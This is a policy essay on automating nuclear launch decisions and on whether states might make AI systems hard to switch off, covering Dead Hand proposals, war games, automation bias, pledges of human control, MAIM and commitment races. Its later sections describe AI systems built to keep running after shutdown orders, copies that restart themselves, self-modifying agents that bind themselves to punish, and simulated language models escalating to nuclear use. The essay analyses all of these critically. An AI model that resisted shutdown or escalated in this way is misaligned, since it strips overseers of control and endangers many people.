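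The submarine's crew were the first people to die in the game. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the deaths "really raised the temperature". The players may have thought that attacking machines was a low-risk way to apply pressure, but those attacks led them step by step to killing people. RAND concluded that weapons with crews may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

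China did gain something from relying on machines. Fukuda notes that China controlled when the conflict escalated, while Japan and the United States, which left more decisions to people, mostly reacted. At the end of the game, the two allies withdrew their fleets from missile range and China declared victory. But the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

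Newer games have mostly studied other dangers. A reporter who played in a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025 wrote in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the game illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis spin out of control. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a game close to the Estonian scenario, in which Russia moves into a Baltic state and later uses nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat. That game's guiding questions were how to end such a war and how the risk of aggression elsewhere would affect it.

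Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI. In simulations at King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, and concluded that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. These experiments are relevant to what an AI might do if it controlled nuclear weapons, but not to whether a human government would believe a threat to give it that control.

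Schwartz and Horowitz recommended in August 2026 that NATO countries hold war games on how to respond to automated nuclear threats. Unlike their surveys, such a game could make players decide whether the system is real while the other side is free to bluff.

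## Will states let AI decide on nuclear launch?

No government has announced that it would let AI order a nuclear launch, and several have promised to keep the decision with people. The best-known argument for giving AI the decision comes from two American deterrence specialists and is mainly about speed. The survey experiments instead tested whether automation makes a threat more frightening.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Radar may miss stealthy cruise missiles because they fly low and by roundabout routes. An attacker could use them first to destroy parts of the American command system.

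They proposed that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate pre-approved response and direct the forces to carry it out. They pointed out that this went further than Perimeter, because the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming weapons. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. They were more hesitant in the article itself, where they called AI "no panacea" and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

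*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. After an election, the new president would go through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a chosen response and authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch.

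This is close to what Belyakov proposed in Moscow in 1985, but the Soviet arrangement waited for nuclear explosions, while the American one would respond to weapons still in flight. The American system would therefore use the trigger most exposed to false alarms.

Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but this is hard to reconcile with automatic mode. The president would have chosen a response in advance to, say, a limited strike on the missile fields, but the system would determine whether a strike was under way and whether it was of that kind. During the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, officers needed to find out whether there were any missiles, rather than get help choosing a response.

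### Would it solve the problem of time?

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new weapons had not changed much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on an ICBM, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but can't reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines off the coast could fire cruise missiles at Washington, but Soviet submarines could do that too.

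The cruise missiles are the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's case, since Blair also thought they would probably arrive undetected. But faster software cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected, and it would not help much against one that arrives in six minutes. On Blair's timeline, American ICBMs leave their silos about 5 to 10 minutes after the president's choice. Even if AI made that choice a minute after the enemy launched, the enemy missile could still land before most of the ICBMs had left, unless the government also automated the launch crews' work.

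A missile with such a short flight would be more dangerous to the president than to silos in the middle of the country. The government would then need someone who can order a launch after the president is dead, which is a different problem from deciding faster. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, letters of last resort for American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up hours longer.

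Lowther and McGiffin considered a force that could absorb a surprise attack and respond afterwards, with missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They granted that it could deter an attack, but objected that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the country's leaders, and that it would disrupt a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The objection about cost is serious, but the one about deaths is weaker, because launching early doesn't stop the warheads already on their way. A force that launches on warning and one that can wait both save lives mainly by deterring an attack, and the one that can wait is less likely to start a war by mistake.

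Their other two alternatives were to strike first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming, or to place missiles near an adversary's borders until it agreed to arms control. Either could give the adversary a new reason to fear a first strike.

### What would the system learn from?

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) pointed out that there are no data on what the run-up to a nuclear attack looks like. A country preparing to strike first may look the same as one preparing to launch because it fears a strike. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2019, noting that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can do that with nuclear war.

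Training data are less scarce for missiles already in flight. Satellites have recorded many test launches, and Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2024 that these records could be used to train algorithms to recognise a launch. But nobody has recorded a mass attack or the conditions in which one would probably occur. O'Brien expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to destroy many of them once it begins. A system that fires when its data disappear could start a nuclear war after a conventional attack on a satellite, but ignoring such losses could cause it to miss a nuclear attack.

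The rarity of real attacks adds to the difficulty, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the system detects 99% of attacks, and its chance of a convincing false alarm is 1% a year. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 9%.

So even a system that raised only one false alarm a century would be wrong about ten times out of eleven when it reported an attack.

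Lowther and McGiffin would handle such errors by giving each task to several algorithms of different design. If the algorithms disagreed, a person would have to step in. This would catch many faults, and the early-warning system already does something similar by checking satellites against radars. If three algorithms each independently misread one signal in 100, all three would misread the same signal once in a million. But if one signal in 1,000 were a forgery good enough to fool all three, they would all be wrong roughly 1,000 times as often.

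Forgery is a realistic worry. Horowitz and his co-authors describe attacks that alter an input so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence, or that corrupt the network's training data. Ordinary software also fails in untested conditions. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line.

### Which states would be most tempted?

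Horowitz and colleagues expect states to be more tempted to automate nuclear launch the less secure they feel. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack gains little from automation and still risks an accident. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept that risk. By this reasoning, the United States should be among the least tempted, so Lowther and McGiffin's case depends on showing that it is no longer secure.

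A simple calculation brings out the difference. Let F be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and M the harm from failing to launch in time when the attack is real. If P is the probability that the alarm is real, launching does less expected harm than waiting only when

P > F/(F + M).

If F is 100 for every state, the threshold depends only on M. A state with submarines safely at sea loses little by waiting, so its M might be 5, and it should launch only if it is more than 95% sure the attack is real. For a state that expects to lose its whole arsenal, M might be 100, which lowers the threshold to 50%. In the earlier example, an alarm that is 9% likely to be real should lead neither state to launch. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 2% while the chance of a false alarm stayed at 1%. The alarm would then be 67% likely to be real, which is enough for the insecure state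 to launch but not the secure one.

The size of M is debatable. If retaliation has no value once deterrence has failed, as Kavka's defender believes, then M is close to zero and nobody should launch on an alarm. But a government that has built its defence on the threat of retaliation probably won't agree.

China is the paper's main example of a state whose officials weigh the two errors differently from American officials. American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials, according to research the paper cites, worry more about missing a real attack because they doubt that their sensors would detect a sudden American strike. In 2019 China was investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise such a strike sooner. This investment is evidence of interest in AI for warning, but not of a plan to let AI launch weapons.

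Two other kinds of government might be drawn to automation. One that faces a much stronger conventional army could use it to make the enemy unsure what would trigger a nuclear launch. One that fears a coup could use it to keep the weapons in the hands of a few trusted people. Automation would free a dictator from relying on hundreds of officers, though he would have to trust the engineers who wrote the software. This complicates the usual view that dictators' desire for control would stop them from automating.

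### A person who only follows the machine

Most governments that use AI in their nuclear forces will probably use it to sort and interpret data, well before any launch order. The United States already does. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission.

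Podvig argues that automating the assessment of warning data, in Russia or the United States, is more worrying than how an operator at Kosvinsky Kamen turns the final key. In Russia, his concern extends to automating the preliminary command.

An error in assessing a warning would probably do more harm in the American system. After a mistaken preliminary command in Moscow, a reserve command post would still have to meet its other conditions before it could order a launch. In the United States, the warning teams' confidence rating can leave the president with about seven minutes to decide. If AI produced that rating and the officers passed it on unchecked, the president would still make the decision, but would base it on the AI's assessment.

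People do defer to machines in this way, which psychologists call automation bias. In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it didn't flag, and followed it when their training suggested it was wrong. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot, an air-defense missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted an incorrect signal. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

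Deference to a computer can also distort judgments that take months. During the Cold War the KGB ran a computer program, VRYAN, to warn Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted their leaders' fears, so its assessments reinforced those fears. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that the leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found a number more convincing than an analyst's opinion.

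The earlier example assumed one serious false alarm every fifty years. If officers deferred so much that they stopped only 5% of these alarms instead of 95%, the risk of accidental war would be almost as high as with no officers at all.

Podvig's claim, though, is only that a person adds little if they act mechanically. He also cites Petrov and the missile divisions that ignored a mistaken order, none of whom acted mechanically. Whether people think for themselves depends partly on what the system shows them. Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash of light. If the screen had shown "flash", he would have had to interpret the signal himself, which would have taken longer but made the warning easier to doubt. Officers could also practise on deliberately false warnings, but somebody would have to keep the practice data out of the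 live system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

AI could make this stage safer as well. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. O'Brien, who opposes an automated launch, thinks software that made such connections at once would be invaluable. Faster processing could give leaders more time to think, unless they use the time saved to act sooner.

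### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. The United States and China made one on November 16, 2024. Five weeks later, the US Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act. The text is available on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US law. The policy still allows AI in early warning and communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the provision.

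In June 2026 a Senate committee went further and approved a prohibition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Commitment | Key wording | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
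| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political statement |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defense act, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Law, but only a statement of policy |
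| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| Senate committee's defense bill, June 2026 | No AI or autonomy in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not law as of December 8, 2026 |

The 2022 joint statement is the broadest of the national promises. The word "informing" extends it to the warning stage, where Podvig sees the danger, although an officer who only passes on a computer's rating could count as "involvement". The US-China wording covers only the decision itself.

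The American texts may also permit Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. A president could claim that choosing the responses in advance and switching the system on were the required human actions, and that the machine only carried out a decision already made. The Senate committee's prohibition would be harder to evade because it covers any use of the technology in a decision to launch. It does not cover the choice of nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI for that in a separate bill.

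The prohibition was still pending at the end of 2026. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only committee. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on December 8. On June 5, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

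The UN vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-weapon state voted against the resolution or abstained (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), including the four whose promises the resolution quoted. The United States voted no, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links to the country's general opposition to international controls on AI. The vote doesn't prove that the four governments meant to break their promises, because they may have objected to other governments supervising their compliance.

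The resolution cited no comparable promise by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and it urged states without one to publish one. North Korea's law instead provides for an automatic launch. The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026, but agreement on the wider military use of AI has been slow. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

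### What would make the promise believable?

Like a Dead Hand, a pledge to keep people in control of nuclear launch binds a government, but to keeping its power to stand down rather than removing it. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on whether other governments believe the pledge, because a state that actually keeps people in control lowers its own risk of accidental war.

If Chinese or Russian leaders believed the United States was secretly automating nuclear launch, they might do the same. Lowther and McGiffin similarly cite Perimeter in arguing for an American version.

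None of these promises includes a way to check it. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a state which automated its forces would struggle to prove it, because the change is in software. A state that had not automated would have the same difficulty proving that. Inspectors could visit a bunker and meet the crew without learning whether the software can bypass them, and the state could switch a system with both modes after they left. Weapons are much easier to count than software is to check, yet even the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026.

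Past assurances are not encouraging either, since President Johnson's secret instructions to his generals contradicted the one he gave voters in 1964.

The best reason to believe the pledges is that most leaders don't want to hand this decision to anyone. They are promising something they would probably do anyway, and Schelling thought such commitments needed little support. But that reason weakens in a crisis, when leaders fear that a first strike will kill them before they can respond. Belyakov proposed switching on the automatic mode at that point, as did Lowther and McGiffin.

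A law that actually banned letting AI decide on nuclear launch would help somewhat. To break it secretly, an American president would need the cooperation of many engineers and officers, any of whom could refuse or tell Congress. Such a law would not reassure anyone about a government that has no independent legislature.

Forces that can survive an attack are more convincing, because foreign governments can observe some of them and because they reduce what a state would gain by cheating. A state with submarines at sea and several places to command them from has little use for a machine that decides in seconds. The United States has such submarines, but it also keeps silo missiles on high alert, and a faster decision would matter most for those missiles.

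## Could the same reasoning lead states to make other AI systems hard to switch off?

A government might also want to give up some control over AI systems that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A rival may be able to exploit an off switch, meaning any technical or legal means by which the responsible government can stop an AI system. A state might therefore let its cyber defences strike back by themselves, remove a switch that an enemy could seize, or promise never to pause AI development. It might also protect its AI projects against sabotage so thoroughly that it loses some control of them. These examples come from one leaked American program and from researchers' proposals and thought experiments. None is a declared government policy of making an AI system impossible to stop.

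### Cyber defences that strike back

In August 2014, *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), described a program called MonsterMind. According to a passage reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), its software would constantly look for internet traffic that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Other programs had done this for decades. Unlike them, MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

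It is unclear how far the program got. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes a secret plan, while Zetter (2014) wrote that the NSA was still developing the system and that details were scant. Both relied on Snowden, whose account is good reason to think somebody at the NSA wanted automatic retaliation but doesn't establish that the system ever operated.

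Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through third countries, so MonsterMind could misidentify the source. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that the program finally prompted him to leak classified documents.

Attackers could cause such mistakes on purpose. Suppose country C wants a conflict between A and B. It attacks A through hijacked computers in B, and A's automated defences strike B. If B has also automated its retaliation, its software strikes back, and the two countries are attacking each other without either government having decided to.

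Cyberattacks are also far more common than missile alarms. If a system answered 10,000 attacks a year and misidentified the attacker in 0.1% of cases, it would hit the wrong target ten times a year. Most of these mistakes would do much less harm than a mistaken missile launch, and engineers could learn from them, but one of the ten might shut down a hospital.

The main attraction of automation here is speed. An attack may be over before an official has read the alert, and AI is making this worse. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the speed and nature of an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. But speed is a much better argument for automatic blocking than for automatic retaliation, because blocking only works during the attack, whereas punishment can wait until investigators know who was responsible.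 A counterattack that disables the attacking machines does have to be quick, but those machines may belong to someone other than the attacker.

Deterrence may not require automation either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals have not specified how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is weak evidence that the threat works, since rivals may have other reasons not to attack the American power grid. But it is an example of a government trying to deter cyberattacks while keeping the power to decide whether to respond.

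### An off switch that an enemy could use

An enemy might learn to trigger an AI system's off switch, as Strategic Air Command feared would happen with destruct devices on missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses AI chips that can be disabled remotely, which would be useful against smugglers. But an army that ran its air defences on such chips would have reason to want some without the feature, because an enemy who stole the codes could turn off the defences on the first day of a war.

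Removing the switch defeats a thief whether or not he knows it is gone, but it deters coercion only if the enemy knows. Otherwise, he may threaten the official who holds the codes and carry out the threat even though the official can't comply. Banks post notices that their safes have time locks for the same reason. Only the defence against coercion is strictly a commitment device, because it works by changing what the enemy believes.

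Removing the off switch reduces expected harm only when eE > mM. Here e is the yearly chance that an enemy uses the switch, and E is the harm this would do. Similarly, m is the yearly chance that the system goes wrong and its owner needs the switch, and M is the harm the switch would then prevent. If E is 10, M is 50 and m is 1%, the chance that an enemy uses the switch would have to be above 5% a year for removal to reduce expected harm.

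The calculation assumes that the owner must either keep the switch as it is or remove it. Usually the owner can also make the switch harder to steal, for instance by splitting the codes between several people, much as Frankel proposed for missiles.

Removing the official switch may also leave a hidden one in place. Delaney mentions in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might insert malicious code into American AI systems during training, or claim to have done so. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.) A government that had removed its own switch would be especially badly placed if the enemy had one.

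### Promising never to pause

A state that might agree to halt AI development gives its rivals a reason to hold out for a halt. It could try to remove that reason by making a halt impossible. For example, a legislature could guarantee funding for ten years, forbid the government to order a pause, and promise developers enormous compensation if one happened anyway. Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, the compensation would make backing down expensive.

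Whether this helps depends on what the rival fears most. Suppose two states, A and B, each get 3 if both pause, a state that races alone gets 4, and A has bound itself to race. The table shows B's choice under two assumptions about the remaining outcomes.

| What B fears most | B's payoff if it pauses | B's payoff if it races | B's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides racing, for example because it leads to war | 1 | −10 | Pause |
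| Falling behind while A races | 0 | 1 | Race |

In the first case, the game of chicken, B gives way and A gets 4 instead of the 3 it would have had from a joint pause. In the second case, B races too and A gets 1, so A has gained nothing from its commitment and has lost the chance of a joint pause.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state would see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its existence. If they are right, the second case is the realistic one, and a promise never to pause would only speed up the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance. Falling a little behind would then be bearable, so B might give way. But A would also gain less from racing alone, so it would have less reason to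 give up the power to pause.

Rivals may already have little hope of a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. A state that binds itself to convince rivals that no pause will come may therefore be giving up its freedom to stop for little or no gain.

A government could also lose the ability to pause without intending to. Delaney points out that private companies make many key decisions about American AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that switching an AI system off becomes harder as people come to depend on it. Foreign governments might find this dependence a more convincing commitment than a law, because they can see it for themselves. But nobody would have created it to influence them, just as the American ability to launch on warning was partly a by-product of plans to hit Soviet targets quickly.

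### Hardening AI projects against sabotage

B can also attack A's AI projects, an option the table leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues built a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. They expect rivals to disable a state's project to gain sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds, because that state might be able to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone. A state that foresees this should hesitate to start.

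Delaney lists what China might do to stop an American project, from mild to extreme:

- cyberattacks on data centers and on the computing runs that train AI models
- covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country

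Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which actions would provoke which response. They treat the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement, as a clear case for sabotage. They also want states to let each other verify what their AI projects are doing, and to avoid protecting those projects in ways that look like preparation to race ahead.

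Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. The saboteur acts to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, so it may well want to carry out its threat, in which case it wouldn't need a commitment device. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project can deter a state no matter who might cause the loss.

Proposals to stop AI projects by force are older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That plan assumed others could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

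Critics doubt this assumption. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that counting chips and data centers is a poor way to measure progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. American intelligence might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Officials would then start their sabotage plans, Arnold writes, unless the plans had already started automatically. Such automated sabotage would have the same problems as MonsterMind, with much higher stakes.

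Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a danger that neither can define. Wildeford and Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the complaint about poor intelligence, but a less convincing one to Mazarr's point about targets. They do argue, however, that current AI projects are easy to sabotage because data centers are huge, security is lax and the supply of chips is fragile.

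Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND also object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful project and lose only 10 more from sabotage than from giving up. By the formula for deterring an attacker, the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 100/110, or 91%, to deter that state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still help even if it fails to deter a state, because the state will have to spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods.

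Delaney estimates that there is about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. The estimates are personal judgments, but they show that someone can find each step fairly likely and still doubt that all three would happen.

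Much of the dispute is about whether states should protect their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

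A state can protect an AI system from enemies without weakening its own control over it. For example, a concrete roof that stops missiles doesn't block the state's order to shut down. The system becomes harder to switch off when it is designed to keep running after its sites lose contact with each other or with the state, such as by spreading copies across many places and letting them restart by themselves.

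Suppose an enemy has a 70% chance of disabling each site, and the owner has a 99% chance of shutting it down. With one site, those are also the chances of stopping the whole system. With twenty independent sites, the enemy's chance of stopping them all falls to 0.08%, which is what the owner wanted. But the owner's chance also falls, to 82%, so in almost one case out of five at least one copy would keep running.

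MAIM itself has the opposite effect, because it requires each state to leave its AI projects open to attack, which in effect gives its rival an off switch. Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "joint off-switch", which would make the arrangement official.

### Would a rival believe that the switch is gone?

The table tests each measure against the four conditions for a working commitment.

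| Measure | Does the rival know? | Can the owner secretly reverse it? | Can the rival still give way? | Can the rival avoid setting it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic cyber retaliation | Not in the case of MonsterMind, which was secret | Yes, by changing the software | Yes, unless its own defences also fire automatically | Not reliably, because others can attack through its computers |
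| Removing an off switch | Only if the owner announces it | Yes, by keeping a hidden switch | Yes, by giving up theft or coercion | Yes, if the system works as intended |
| Law against pausing | Yes | Hard to do secretly, but the legislature can repeal it openly | Yes, unless it has passed the same law | No, because the state races whatever the rival does |
| Hardened AI projects | Partly, since large sites are visible but software is not | A bunker is hard to undo, but a secret shutdown command is easy to keep | Yes, by giving up sabotage | Yes, unless the system itself goes wrong |

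The law against pausing is the most visible of these measures, but it isn't a deterrent threat, because a state that will race whatever its rival does gives that rival no reason to behave well.

The other three measures depend on software, so they are as hard to prove as an automated nuclear launch system. Even an honest inspection of a modern AI system may reveal little, because the behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. The owner may therefore not know how the system would respond to a shutdown order.

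A state could bluff by announcing that it had removed an AI system's off switch while secretly keeping it. Rivals will suspect this, so the announcement will do little to convince them.

Delaney considers a software commitment meant to reassure a rival. The United States could require its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. China would then have less to fear from American superintelligence. But an AI that prevents its own government from changing a rule reduces that government's control, and the government could not correct the rule if it turned out to be badly written. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to bind itself this far.

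### If rivals could read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what would happen if the problem of proof disappeared. In the game he studied in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before it gives its output. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), credit the basic concept to a 1988 paper by Howard.

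This table covers the case in which falling behind is the worst outcome. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get one more point by racing, whatever the other does. Two players who simply choose an action will both race and get 1 point each, although each would prefer that both paused.

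Now suppose both sides submit the same program, which pauses if the other side's program is identical to it and races otherwise. The two texts match, so both sides pause and get 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program races. B can then get at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. The same holds for A. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

The program commits its owner to one action if the rival cooperates and another if the rival doesn't, which throwing away a steering wheel cannot do. It also works without a court or repeated play.

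Tennenholtz proved a more general result. A player's threat point is the payoff it can secure even when the others do their worst to it, which is 1 in this game. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine who gets the better deal, and some of the results are very unequal. Suppose A always pauses and B pauses only half the time. A then gets 1.5 on average and B gets 3.5. This is still an equilibrium, because A would get no more than 1 by submitting a different program.

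Program equilibrium would also be hard to apply to states. The program that Oesterheld (2018) restates in *Robust program equilibrium* cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two governments that wrote the same policy with different punctuation would race. Tennenholtz assumes that both programs run on a shared computer and that the players then carry out the programs' outputs, but a government could show its rival one program and run another, or ignore the output. He also assumes that a faulty program hurts the player who submitted it and benefits the others, but a faulty AI system could hurt everyone.

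### The hurry to commit first

If commitments did become easy to prove, states might rush to make them. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger for AI systems that can rewrite themselves. He considers agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms, so everyone wants to commit before thinking the matter through.

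In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. Suppose they have 100 to divide, and one will punish any offer below 55 while the other will punish any offer below 50. Their demands exceed the total by only 5, but no division satisfies both, and neither can back down.

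To commit first, a state must bind itself before the other side does and make sure the other side knows. States might face the same pressure to be first in removing off switches from AI systems. If a Chinese government expected the United States to announce an AI system that nobody could stop, it might rush to announce its own with less testing.

States could make the race less rewarding by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose a fair split of the 100 is 50 each, and one side commits itself to taking 60 or nothing. If the other side always accepts, the first side gets 60. If the other side accepts only 80% of the time, the first side expects 48 and would have done better to ask for 50. This policy also reduces the second side's expected share from 40 to 32, and between armed states each refusal could mean war. States could also agree that commitments take effect only after a delay, during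 which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own.

Kokotajlo thought agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle the problem well, and he did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He was less sure about the AI systems people will build. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in 2025 that superintelligent systems could avoid the problem, but a note dated April 16 of that year reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

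Governments are not much like Kokotajlo's agents, because they care about their reputation, resent threats and take months to pass a law. The worst version of the race is therefore unlikely between states as they are now, but it becomes more relevant if they hand negotiations or military responses to AI systems that can bind themselves in seconds.

### Where AI differs from a nuclear force

Perimeter lay dormant until leaders activated it, but an AI system that defends networks or runs a power grid works and makes decisions all the time. Over ten years, it is active for about 260 times as long as a system that leaders switch on for a single two-week crisis.

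The three conditions for a Soviet reserve command post to act were also narrow, and engineers could examine how each might be met by mistake. Nobody can draw up a similar list for a general AI system, because it may do harm in ways its designers never considered. A cyber defence system might correctly identify an attack and still respond by deleting data that a hospital needs.

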